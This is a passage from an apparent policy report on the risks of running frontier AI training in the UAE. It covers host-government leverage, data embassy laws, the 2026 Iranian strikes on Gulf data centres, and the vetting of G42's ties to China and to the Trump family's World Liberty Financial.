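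But whoever has the building does not necessarily control everything in it. *Sovereign 2.0* (2026), a paper on cloud systems, cites a Canadian government warning that data in the cloud may be subject to foreign law wherever the servers are. France's cybersecurity agency certifies cloud services partly on how well they protect customers against such laws. Both governments had reason to have US law in mind.

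Control of a training job also depends on network cables. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns compliance and where data is stored, from operational sovereignty, which depends on who controls how data moves. It treats telecommunications companies as central because they decide the routes. Without an outside connection, a training run can continue for a while, but engineers in California could no longer supervise it, and new checkpoints could not leave the country by network.

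### What the United States could do in return

The United States has strong ways to retaliate. BIS could refuse licences for the next shipment of chips, American companies could withdraw their engineers, and suppliers could stop sending parts and software updates. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* (2026) describes the relationship as "asymmetric interdependence", in which the United States needs the Gulf in order to expand quickly, while the Gulf states need American technology to diversify their economies. Because computing depends on chips, software, energy and data centres together, CSIS expects any one party to have only limited and conditional power to disrupt it.

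But these measures work slowly. The host can stop a run in minutes, while chips already in the building would keep working for months or years without new deliveries. The threat of these measures should deter a government that wants to host the next three generations of models. It would deter much less in a war or a domestic crisis, when the government might care more about the coming week than about future models. War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, calls American leverage in the Gulf fragile unless Washington can enforce the terms it sets.

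The developer could act faster, by cancelling logins and withholding the encryption keys. This would help against seizure, provided the encryption holds, but it would not help the developer finish its run, because it stops the same computation that the host was threatening to stop. An off switch inside the chips would have the same drawback, and would also give hackers a target and foreign buyers a reason to look for other suppliers.

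Promises between governments are meant to keep a dispute from getting that far. When BIS opened its validated end user programme to data centres in 2024, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that Washington might ask for on-site reviews, regular reporting and security commitments from the host government. A host would lose more by breaking a promise to the United States, such as one in the US-UAE partnership, than by breaking a contract with OpenAI. But the developer would depend on Washington to take up its case, and Washington might give priority to something else it wanted from the host.

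### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, where the host country agrees to let another country's law apply. Estonia set up the first one in Luxembourg after Russia's annexation of Crimea raised the question of how an occupied state would keep its records. According to Euronews (2019), a 2017 agreement makes the premises "inviolable", like those of an ordinary embassy. Luxembourg's officials may not search or requisition the servers.

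Estonia's site in Luxembourg holds backups, including the land, population and business registers, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper*. If Luxembourg cut the power, Estonia would still have the originals at home. If a host government did the same to a training run, the developer would have only the checkpoints it had already sent elsewhere. Digital Watch reports that Jovan Kurbalija, who heads the diplomacy organisation Diplo, objects to calling sites like Estonia's "digital embassies" because they do not represent a state or conduct diplomacy.

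Bahrain went further with a law that also covers private companies. Its *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* places a foreign customer's content under the exclusive jurisdiction of the customer's home country. "Content" includes the computational results a customer obtains from the service, which seems to cover checkpoints and finished weights. Bahrain's authorities must help enforce final orders from that country's courts.

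The protection in Bahrain's law has gaps that matter for training. The cabinet has to designate both the foreign country and the data centre, and it can withdraw either designation on 120 days' notice, which is just long enough to finish a run like GPT-4's. The law also defines a provider as one that serves the public, so a cluster built for a single developer might not qualify. It protects only content and does not guarantee electricity, visas or the right to keep using the chips.

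Saudi Arabia published a similar proposal in 2025, the draft Global AI Hub Law. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law* describes three arrangements under it: one for foreign governments, one for operators under an agreement between two governments, and one for ordinary cloud providers whose customers want their home country's law to apply. The cabinet could end any of these to protect national security or sovereignty, again with at least 120 days to move the data. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* lists the law as still a draft. EnterpriseAM, relaying Bloomberg, reported the idea that the law could let the United States control computing power in Saudi Arabia and keep it from China.

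The UAE has preferred agreements with individual countries, according to Computer Weekly. In January 2026 G42 began offering Digital Embassies, in which an agreement between two governments settles whose law applies. Core42, G42's cloud business, provides the software that enforces those rules. G42 is aiming the offer at foreign governments that want computing power for their own data. If an American developer worried about the Emirati state used the same arrangement, it would be relying on a legal promise from that state, enforced by software from a company close to it.

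Data embassies are a reasonable protection against legal orders for data, the third step in the table. They would be much more useful to a developer if they also guaranteed power and access for the length of a training run, with no exception for national security. A host is unlikely to agree to this, since it would be giving up control of a gigawatt of its own grid.

### The host's own complaint

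The UAE faces a different danger. It supplies the land, the power and much of the money, but Washington can still make the site useless by withholding chips, software or staff. US export rules continue to apply to the chips after the sale, so the owner may not be free to resell them or rent them to whom it likes. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that a country relying on foreign providers could have its access throttled or cut in a crisis, when it needs it most. They add that a local data centre only partly solves this, because the hardware and the updates still come from abroad.

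Europeans have the same complaint about ordinary cloud computing. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (2026) quotes observers who describe European governments and companies as "bound hand and foot" to American providers. It also argues that the location of the servers may matter little to the customer. The June 2026 order against Anthropic strengthened the complaint by showing that Washington could cut off foreign users overnight.

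The complaint is fair, and the developer's safeguards strengthen it, because every key that OpenAI can revoke from California reduces the UAE's control over the site. A government in that position has good reason to train its own operators, keep some chips for itself and maintain relations with Chinese suppliers. Each of these steps would weaken the American leverage that is supposed to protect the training run. That leverage also works only as a threat. If Washington stopped the chip deliveries, perhaps over a dispute unrelated to OpenAI, the host would have much less to lose by switching off the run.

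## Assessing the risk of military attack on the site

A developer cannot bargain with a foreign army that wants to destroy its data centre, as it can with a host government. A developer's board could treat an air raid on a commercial data centre as a remote possibility until 2026, when Iran hit several of Amazon's data centres in the Gulf and threatened the site of Stargate UAE.

### The strikes of 2026

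On 28 February the United States and Israel began bombing Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated the next day with missiles and drones against the UAE, Bahrain and other Gulf states, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*. Drones hit two UAE data centres of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and another landed near a third site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from putting out fires, according to Chan's *Iran’s revenge* (2026). The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that the disruption affected businesses, financial institutions and government bodies.

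Amazon had planned for the loss of a building by dividing each of its regions into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centres that can take over from one another. But all the zones in a region lie within 100 kilometres of each other, and the strikes knocked out two of the three in the UAE at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this made the standard recovery plans fail.

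The damage lasted far longer than the first reports suggested. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September, 198 days after the first strikes, Amazon said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had already moved elsewhere, some using backups. Amazon was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. By then, the disruption in Bahrain will probably have lasted at least ten months, about three times as long as it took to train GPT-4.

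In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran attacked it during the war.

A ceasefire in April held for about three months. On 21 July, after President Trump had declared it over, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. Nicol-Schwarz and Lim could not verify the claim (*Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, 2026). A CNN report from early August, published by Egypt Independent as *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), described satellite images of extensive damage there, though some of it may date from the spring.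 CNN counted at least five data centres in the region, including one Iranian one, that Iran or the United States had attacked.

Iran's threats continued into the winter. In October, Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned that Iran would attack cables, data centres and AI facilities if the war escalated sharply again (Fortune, *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities*, 2026). On 30 November he said that if Washington resumed military action, Iran would strike the data centres that American companies are building in the region and set off a crisis worse than that of 1929 (Hürriyet Daily News, *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*). His economic prediction is doubtful, because the Gulf would hold only about 12% of the world's AI computing power in 2030 even if it met all its targets. The threat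 of attack is more credible, since Iran has already attacked such sites in two rounds of fighting.

### Why a cluster is an easy target

A gigawatt data centre is too large to hide. The original plan for the Abu Dhabi campus covered 26 square kilometres, and outside researchers follow the construction of Stargate UAE on satellite images, as a military can. Chan notes that the guards, fences, cameras and alarms at an ordinary data centre are meant to keep out intruders and offer no defence against missiles.

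An attacker can also take a large cluster offline without hitting the chips, as the Brookings researchers point out, by disabling the cooling systems, transformers or generators. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so they have to shut down soon after the cooling fails, even if the building is intact. Amazon's water damage suggests that the water used to put out a fire can also ruin servers the fire never reached.

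Training makes the problem worse, because losing part of the cluster stops the whole run, at least until engineers rearrange the job. If a missile disabled one of the two Abilene-sized buildings that a run like Astra needs, the developer could try to continue on half the chips, but the rest of the run would take at least twice as long. Rebuilding would take even longer. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE took about 22 months on average, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

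### Hardening, burial and air defence

The simplest protection is a stronger building. Reuters reports that the Emirati authorities are likely to use blast-resistant concrete and add backup power and cooling. Philip Wray, head of property at the insurer MSIG USA, told CNN that data centres are essentially giant warehouses full of expensive equipment and that there is little anyone can do to harden them against bombs and drones. He is probably right about a direct hit by a large missile, but thicker walls and spare generators might have limited the damage from the near miss in Bahrain.

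Reuters could not determine how the planned changes would affect costs, but a rough calculation suggests that money would not be the main obstacle. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a gigawatt at $44 billion, of which about $14 billion is for things other than computing hardware. If hardening raised that $14 billion by 25%, a figure assumed here for illustration, it would add $3.5 billion, or 8% of the total. The extra construction time might matter more to a developer in a hurry.

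Burial protects the chips better than concrete does. Companies in the United States, China and Europe have put data centres in disused mines, Cold War bunkers and caves. Officials in the UAE are considering underground sites, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as military data. Most of the country is flat desert, so the mountain sites would have to be in the north and north-east. But an underground cluster still has to release its heat into the open air and draw power from outside. Removing a gigawatt of heat takes a lot of cooling equipment on the surface, and destroying that equipment would stop the training run as surely as destroying the chips.

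Air defence can protect the equipment outside as well. Three of Reuters' sources said the redesign includes drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming. The Brookings researchers doubt that these measures would work reliably against a sustained swarm of cheap drones. The table below supports their doubt. It gives the chance that at least one drone gets through, assuming that the defences stop each drone independently with the same probability.

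| Chance of stopping each drone | 10 drones | 40 drones | 100 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 40% | 87% | 99% |
| 99% | 10% | 33% | 63% |

A single drone might stop a training run if it hit the main substation, though it would not destroy a gigawatt site. The real odds of a damaging strike could be higher, because a swarm can use up the interceptors, or lower, because many drones that get through will miss anything important.

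Defences around the Al Dhafra base might also cover the neighbouring cluster. But Iran has reasons to attack the base itself, and a stray drone could hit the data centre instead.

### The redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

In September 2026 Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising its plan for the whole five-gigawatt project. Six people, including an American official and a Western diplomat, described the discussions. Four of them said the single campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan. G42 said that work was "progressing as planned" and that the details were under continuous review.

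Several later accounts still describe one large campus. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), from late October, places the one-gigawatt cluster within a five-gigawatt campus. A mid-November press release in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) repeats the original area of 26 square kilometres. Both seem to repeat the announced plan, which no public announcement has replaced, so neither is strong evidence that the UAE has dropped the redesign.

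The accounts also conflict less than they seem to, because the redesign mostly concerns the later phases. Two of Reuters' sources expected the first phase to go ahead at its present site with some added protection, and the rest to be spread over several locations. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) blurs this distinction, since the $30 billion is the cost of Stargate UAE, the part that is staying together. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that state-backed companies kept building in Abu Dhabi throughout the war and took measures to protect workers when the fighting was at its worst.

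The redesign therefore changes little for a frontier training run over the next few years. The cluster with enough computing power for such a run by 2028 would still be in one place, next to an air base, and shown on a map that Iran has published. It may not have a tenant yet, as OpenAI had still not signed a lease in September, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by MSN as *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026).

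### Why dispersal helps a service more than a training run

Spreading computers over many sites works well for inference because, if one site fails, the others can answer its requests, perhaps more slowly. Amazon's experience shows that this approach has limits even for ordinary cloud services. An accidental fire usually damages only one site, but an enemy can hit several on the same night. Sites spread across the UAE would be further apart than Amazon's zones but would all still be within Iran's range.

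Suppose a company has five equal sites, each with an independent 5% chance of being knocked offline at some point in a three-month period. A chatbot service would lose at most 5% of its capacity on average, and the chance of losing all five sites would be negligible. A training run spread over the same sites needs all of them and the links between them, so its chance of being interrupted is 23% (1 − 0.95^5), compared with 5% for a run at a single site. In a real war the risks would not be independent, and one huge site would attract more missiles than five smaller ones. The comparison still shows that spreading one tightly connected run across all the sites does not make it safer, even if the developer can solve the technical problems.

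The developer could instead keep the run at one of the dispersed sites and hold another in reserve. If the UAE split the remaining four gigawatts evenly among ten sites, each would have 400 megawatts, enough for a run of Astra's size but far less than the 4 to 16 gigawatts that Epoch AI projects for a single run in 2030. After an attack, the developer could move the run to the second site if it had a recent checkpoint outside the damaged building and was willing to take the second site's chips away from paying customers.

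Copying the checkpoint abroad is the cheapest of these protections and possibly the most important. Amazon permanently lost data that customers had stored only in the affected zones. A developer that kept its checkpoints only at the site would lose months of training, while one that copied them to another country daily would lose at most a day's work, though it would still have to find new chips. But a strict limit on outgoing data, meant to prevent theft, could force staff to fly the copies out of Abu Dhabi, which they probably could not do while missile attacks kept the airspace closed.

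### From cloud sites to a frontier cluster

The buildings that Iran damaged were ordinary cloud facilities, and no frontier training run is known to have been lost in the attacks. Amazon's customers could move to other regions because cloud computing is available almost everywhere. An American developer with a half-finished run would need more than 100,000 unused chips in one place to continue it elsewhere, and few companies have that many. The 2026 strikes are therefore better evidence of how likely an attack is than of how it would affect a frontier developer.

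Iran justified the Bahrain strikes by citing Amazon's work for the American military. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* points out that the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's model Claude. A cluster that only trained commercial models would give Iran less of an excuse, but it would be unwise to rely on that. Andrew Reddie, a professor of public policy at Berkeley, told CNN that data centres carry no label showing whether they hold military data, and that to Iran an Amazon building "might as well have an American flag painted all over it". Iran threatened Stargate UAE before the cluster was running, and Rezaei's November threat was openly economic.

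If a board schedules a training run for a quiet period, fighting may resume before the run ends. The spring ceasefire lasted roughly as long as GPT-4's training, so a developer that started a run of that length when the ceasefire began would have been at or near the end of it when missile attacks resumed. A developer training in Abilene, Texas, would not have to schedule around a ceasefire. Iran could try sabotage there, but drones launched from Iran cannot reach the site.

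### Does American investment bring American protection?

Just Security describes earlier speculation that the Gulf states invested in American AI partly to secure US military support in a future without oil. If the investment did secure that support, a developer could count American air defences as part of the site's security.

The war gives little support to the idea that American ownership protects a site. It did not deter Iran, which hit Amazon's buildings on the second day of the war and attacked Bahrain again in July. The United States responded by bombing an Iranian data centre, and in July it struck Iran on ten consecutive nights, which US Central Command said was meant to protect commercial shipping. Such strikes might discourage another attack, but they would not restart an interrupted training run.

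Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that American investment drew the attacks, because Washington treated that investment as a test of loyalty and then used the data centres for its military. Helima Croft, a strategist at RBC Capital Markets, similarly told CNN that six Gulf states' alignment with the United States had exposed their data centres to Iran. Together, these states had promised over $2 trillion for AI projects with the United States and agreed to drop comparable Chinese technology.

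That argument is slightly overstated. Iran also attacked refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions, and it struck countries that had hosted American troops since long before the AI boom. Gulf data centres would have been in some danger whoever owned them. No one can know how much more Iran would have fired if the United States had had less at stake. Washington might defend a running frontier cluster more vigorously than it defended Amazon's servers, since it would have much more to lose.

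But the higher stakes would give Iran leverage too. Rezaei made his threat conditional on American military action, which the UAE cannot prevent. A president considering strikes on Iran would have to count America's most advanced training run among the likely losses. Iran would also know that the developer had a strong reason to lobby against the strikes.

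## Vetting the local partner, with G42 as the main case

For a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the choice of local partner affects the risks of insider theft and chip misuse far more than it affects the threat from Iranian missiles. The local partner there is G42. American officials worried for years about its dealings with China, then approved advanced chips for it in November 2025. A licensing official or a developer's board has to decide how much of the earlier worry still applies.

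### A checklist for partners

The withdrawn diffusion rule still has the most detailed public list of things to check. Two weeks before the rule came out, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo Calling For Redlines* (2025), from a senior Republican and a senior Democrat, asked the Commerce Department for strict red lines against companies tied to the party. BIS then set the conditions in the table, among others, for validated end users. The table mentions only China, but the conditions also covered Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo.

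| Subject of the check | What BIS required |
|---|---|
| Ownership | No Chinese ownership, control or influence, with attention to the ties of owners and senior managers |
| Suppliers | No dependence on Chinese advanced chips or network equipment, or on equipment that US telecoms regulators list as a security risk, such as Huawei's |
| Investments | Compliance with US limits on investing in Chinese technology, and notice of any joint venture with a Chinese company |
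| Past transfers | A review of any unauthorised technology transfers |
| Military ties | No ties to military or military-intelligence users, including joint research |
| Staff | No unescorted access for people who had worked for the Chinese state |

BIS aimed the ownership test, like its staff rules, at China, so a company that answered to its own government could pass it. The clause on military ties is less clear because it names no country. If it covered ties to a company's own country's forces, G42 could hardly have passed, since its chairman was the UAE's national security adviser. American cloud companies with Pentagon contracts would have failed too, so BIS presumably meant ties to other countries' forces.

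### G42's origins

G42 started in Abu Dhabi in 2018. Sheikh Tahnoun, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs and controls it, and the American investment firm Silver Lake bought a minority stake for about $800 million in 2021. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* cites reports that G42 absorbed much of DarkMatter, a state-controlled company that spied on journalists, activists and the government's opponents before breaking up after a scandal in 2019.

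G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had been a leader of Pegasus, a subsidiary of DarkMatter (no relation to the Israeli spyware). The Wire China, drawing partly on company records, reports that Pegasus opened a subsidiary in Beijing in 2015, with Xiao as its executive director, and signed an agreement with Huawei two years later. It is unclear what the Beijing office did. Xiao and G42 also helped create ToTok, a messaging app that used technology from a Chinese company. The New York Times found that the Emirati government had used the app to spy on millions of phones.

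This history raises at least as much concern about Abu Dhabi as about Beijing. If the reports are right, people now at G42 have helped the Emirati state spy before, and a developer would be keeping its weights in a building that G42 put up. BIS's conditions addressed this only through general requirements to respect human rights and prevent unlawful surveillance.

### The break with China

In November 2023 the New York Times reported that US officials had pressed G42 to cut its ties with Chinese companies, including Huawei, which had supplied G42's technology infrastructure. Fortune (2023) reported that the sources were government officials speaking on background. The officials feared that G42 could pass advanced American technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government. The Decoder reported that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had raised the matter with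 Sheikh Tahnoun in person.

Xiao at first said he had not finished reading the story. Within two weeks he told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides," and G42 said it would use American hardware, according to a second article in Fortune (2023). His statement supports the earlier reports better than any unnamed official's account could, because a company without important Chinese partners would not have had to choose.

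In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, asked Commerce to consider adding G42 to the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. He cited documents that his committee had reviewed and alleged that G42 had business relationships with Chinese military companies, state-owned enterprises and intelligence services (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military*, 2024). He also warned that American hardware and software could reach G42's affiliates in China. G42 did not respond to The Washington Times (2024).

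A month later Gallagher welcomed the news that G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). A senior G42 representative told the CSIS researchers that it had given up its holdings in ByteDance and in two former Huawei businesses, xFusion and Honor, in November 2023. G42 also said it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7–2 billion, though one of its representatives admitted that much of this had already lost value. Microsoft officials told the researchers that their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment. Microsoft had a large investment in G42 and wanted it to look safe, but its account is still better evidence than G42's own because it sent staff to look.

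The sale of the investments is less convincing. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that they had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. CSIS considers this "more of a reorganization than true divestment". The move might have satisfied BIS's investment test, which applied to a company's parents and subsidiaries but not clearly to a sister company under the same chairman. An official would then have had to use the ownership test, which allowed BIS to consider the owners' dealings with Chinese companies.

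CSIS also cites a Lunate fund that tracks an index of Chinese shares and has Alibaba as its largest holding. This adds little, because an index fund buys whatever is in the index and has almost no influence over the companies.

### Microsoft's $1.5 billion and its conditions

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, after what it called "close consultation" with both governments, and the deal included an agreement giving them security assurances. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, publicly called the partnership a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei, according to Fortune (2024). He is one of the few officials to have defended G42's change of direction by name.

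The known terms come mostly from press reports. CSIS, citing Semafor, reports that G42 is barred from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and that it needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or with militaries. Contractors for the US Defense Department test the Microsoft-operated data centres for weaknesses that China could exploit. These terms make Microsoft a private enforcer of US policy. It has engineers on site and can cut off its services, but it would lose business by doing so.

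In July 2024 two Republican committee chairmen, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, asked Sullivan for an intelligence assessment of the deal. According to The Japan Times, they wanted it before a second phase that would send chips and model weights to the UAE. Their letter raised concerns but presented no new findings. By the end of the year BIS had reportedly licensed H100 chips for a Microsoft-operated data centre in the UAE.

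The CSIS researchers toured a G42 data centre and saw nothing that contradicted the company's claim that its security matched normal American commercial standards. G42 showed them documents listing more than 100 extra controls and checks on customers, with particular attention to any customer who trains frontier models. The researchers could not tell how well the controls worked in practice.

One G42 executive complained that compliance had made the company's costs too high and was driving customers to less strict competitors. The complaint suggests that the controls have some effect, but high costs and lost customers would also give G42 a reason to relax them once attention moves elsewhere.

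G42's own controls may not cover every company involved in the site. Khazna is the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE. At the time of the CSIS visit, G42 owned 60% of Khazna and the state telecoms company e& owned the other 40%. In February 2024, the same month that G42 confirmed its break with China, e& signed a new agreement with Huawei on energy-efficient networks that also covered data centres. Vetting only G42 would have missed this link to Huawei, though the link does not mean that Microsoft's data centres contain Huawei equipment.

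### The missile report

The Financial Times published the most serious allegation so far on 25 October 2025. According to the report, US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had given Huawei technology that China's military then used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. The technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, says the missiles reportedly outrange some American ones and could give Chinese stealth fighters a substantial advantage.

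The sources were anonymous, and the intelligence behind their account is not public. It is unclear whether G42 knew that the software would reach the Chinese military. Middle East Eye reported no reply from the company and noted that the UAE might not have broken any law. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee, describes what G42 passed on as US technology. That description goes further than Middle East Eye's summary and fits poorly with the possibility that the transfer was legal.

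If the allegation is true, it would count heavily against G42 under BIS's tests for past transfers and military ties. But the intelligence dates from before G42's break with China, so it does not show that G42 broke its later promises. The allegation also illustrates how a software transfer can do military damage even when no chips are smuggled, since Huawei could have received the software through an ordinary business relationship of the kind G42 now says it has ended.

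US officials were still divided in the autumn of 2025. Middle East Eye, citing Bloomberg, reported that the first chip licences under the new US–UAE agreement included none for G42. The Wall Street Journal had reported that some officials wanted to deny the company any direct access. On 19 November, less than four weeks after the missile report, Commerce authorised 35,000 Nvidia chips for G42.

### Smuggled chips and rented computing time

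Since then the worry has been more about who might use the new chips than about what G42 once gave Huawei. Smugglers can ship the chips to China. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary on export policy, cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. Chinese companies can also rent time on chips that stay abroad. The commentary cites research by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which attributes a quarter of China's AI computing power to such remote access.

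Epoch AI's estimate implies that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, as many as Stargate UAE should hold when complete. If G42 or a dishonest tenant diverted 5% of that cluster to China, it would add about 5% to China's 2025 total. Diverting the same share of an ordinary commercial data centre would add very little.

There is little public evidence of chip diversion in the UAE. A June 2025 Reuters article, republished by The New Arab as *US-UAE multi-billion dollar AI data campus deal not finalised*, mentions an organised ring that had smuggled AI chips to China from several countries, including the UAE. The article does not link G42 to the ring. It also reports that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were still active in the UAE.

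In the best-known cases of renting, Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in foreign data centres in Southeast Asia. No comparable case in the UAE appears to have become public. This is weak evidence that there were none, because such rentals were generally lawful under US export rules until November 2026, so data centres had little reason to report them.

BIS left the UAE off its November list of five countries with a higher risk of diversion. The omission is mildly reassuring, though the UAE was already under separate rules and might not have needed listing.

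The November rule requires a licence for data centres with large Chinese customers, but the requirement depends on what the exporter knows. If a Chinese company rents through a firm registered in Abu Dhabi, the exporter may never find out. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* therefore argues that cloud companies themselves should have to verify their customers. Dent (2026), in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, asks whether Gulf operators can establish who owns the companies that rent from them.

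Inspectors would detect large-scale diversion more easily than small-scale diversion. The rule's threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 0.04% of the finished Stargate UAE cluster. An inspector who checked who was using 1,000 randomly chosen H100-equivalents would have a 68% chance of missing a tenant of that size (0.99962^1,000), but would almost certainly find a tenant with 1% of the cluster. A Chinese frontier run on the scale of Astra would need more than a tenth of the cluster and could not stay hidden for long, unless its front company looked like a legitimate customer.

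If OpenAI rents the whole of Stargate UAE, G42 will have no chips there to offer other customers. The greater danger is at G42's other sites, where G42 chooses the customers. An export-control breach at one of them could stop the next delivery for OpenAI's cluster, even if OpenAI had never heard of the customer involved. BIS says it may respond to evasion by putting companies on the Entity List or temporarily banning exports to them, and it may also impose new licence requirements on a country that tolerates evasion.

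### The World Liberty stake

Vetting also depends on who does it. On 16 January 2025, the day after BIS published the diffusion rule and four days before President Trump's inauguration, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoun agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial for $500 million. World Liberty is a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons founded with the family of Steve Witkoff, who later became Trump's envoy to the Middle East. The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase a year later.

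Senate Banking Democrats report, mostly from press accounts, that at least $187 million of the first payment went to Trump family companies and at least $31 million to the Witkoffs. Xiao joined World Liberty's board, as did Martin Edelman, G42's general counsel. Another G42 executive became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42.

In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun also controls, would use World Liberty's digital dollars to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The issuer of such a currency can invest the real dollars that back it and keep the interest, which at 4% would be $80 million a year. Bloomberg estimated the Trump family's share at about $30 million.

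The Democrats' report lists ten later government decisions that benefited the UAE and raises the possibility of an "unprecedented 'pay to play' scheme". Timing alone does not prove a deal, and several of the decisions have other explanations. For example, chip companies and European officials had also objected to the diffusion rule. The approval of chips for G42 looks worse because it reversed years of caution about one company, whose chairman had by then become a business partner of the president's family.

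Senator Warren and three fellow Democrats, Chris Van Hollen, Andy Kim and Elissa Slotkin, introduced S. Res. 598, a resolution calling on Trump to reverse the decision to export advanced chips to the UAE. On 5 February 2026, Warren said that Trump denied knowing about the deal, and she responded that his own son had signed it, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor* (2026). A resolution of the Senate alone has no legal force, so it could not have cancelled a licence even if it had passed.

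The US Commerce Department nonetheless loosened export controls on the UAE further in July 2026, opening the way for the UAE government to get AI chips and other sensitive technology without a licence (Hawkins, 2026, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*). Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud business Core42, said the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

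None of this is evidence that G42 has diverted a chip, but it makes an official approval less informative. A developer's board could normally treat a licence as a sign that people with access to secret intelligence had examined the partner and found the risk acceptable. Here the president's family had a financial interest in good relations with the partner's chairman, so the board should check the partner more thoroughly itself. It should also consider that a later administration might reopen the decision, possibly in the middle of a training run.

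### How far the past predicts the future

At the time of the alleged missile transfer in 2022, G42 ran on Huawei equipment and had no American investment on the scale of Microsoft's. It now depends on American chips and tenants for a campus worth tens of billions of dollars, and it could lose both if a breach were proven. Some of its earlier dealings with China may also have been legal, which would make it a better risk than a company that had broken a promise. There is no public proof that G42 has broken its promises since 2023, although the transfer of its investments to Lunate came close to evading one.

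However, G42 still has the same chairman and chief executive. The UAE's shift away from China is also conditional. Emirati officials told CSIS that they were willing to break with China in AI mainly because they thought the United States was ahead. One government strategist called a complete break with China "anathema", and the Emirati air force trained with China's in Xinjiang in July 2024. If Chinese chips became good and plentiful enough, G42 would have less reason to keep its promises. Its past is therefore a better guide to what it might do under different incentives than to what it is likely to do next year.

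G42's three years without a proven breach are encouraging, but how encouraging depends on whether anybody would have noticed one. Suppose an official starts with a 30% suspicion that a partner is secretly passing technology to China, and that investigators would catch such a partner with a probability of 20% in any year. After three years without a discovery, the suspicion falls only to 18%:

0.30 × 0.80³ ÷ (0.30 × 0.80³ + 0.70) ≈ 0.18

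If regular inspections raised the yearly chance of discovery to 60%, the same three years would bring the chance of undiscovered misconduct below 3%. The starting figures are invented. A licensing official who wants G42's record to count for more should therefore insist on better inspections.

Equipment is the easiest part of G42's break with China to inspect, especially at Stargate UAE, which G42 is building from scratch. Inspectors can compare purchase records with what is in the racks and follow the cables to whichever telecoms company carries the data out. Investments are harder to check because private funds in Abu Dhabi need not publish everything they hold, and a stake can quickly move to a sister company. BIS could require every company under Sheikh Tahnoun's control to disclose its investments as a condition of a licence, though he might refuse.

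Personal relationships are nearly impossible to verify. G42's sale of its ByteDance shares did not end Xiao's contacts from his years running an office in Beijing. A developer can do little about whom G42's executives know, but it can limit what they could pass on by keeping G42's staff away from the weights and the training code.

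## Weighing the arguments of AI safety researchers

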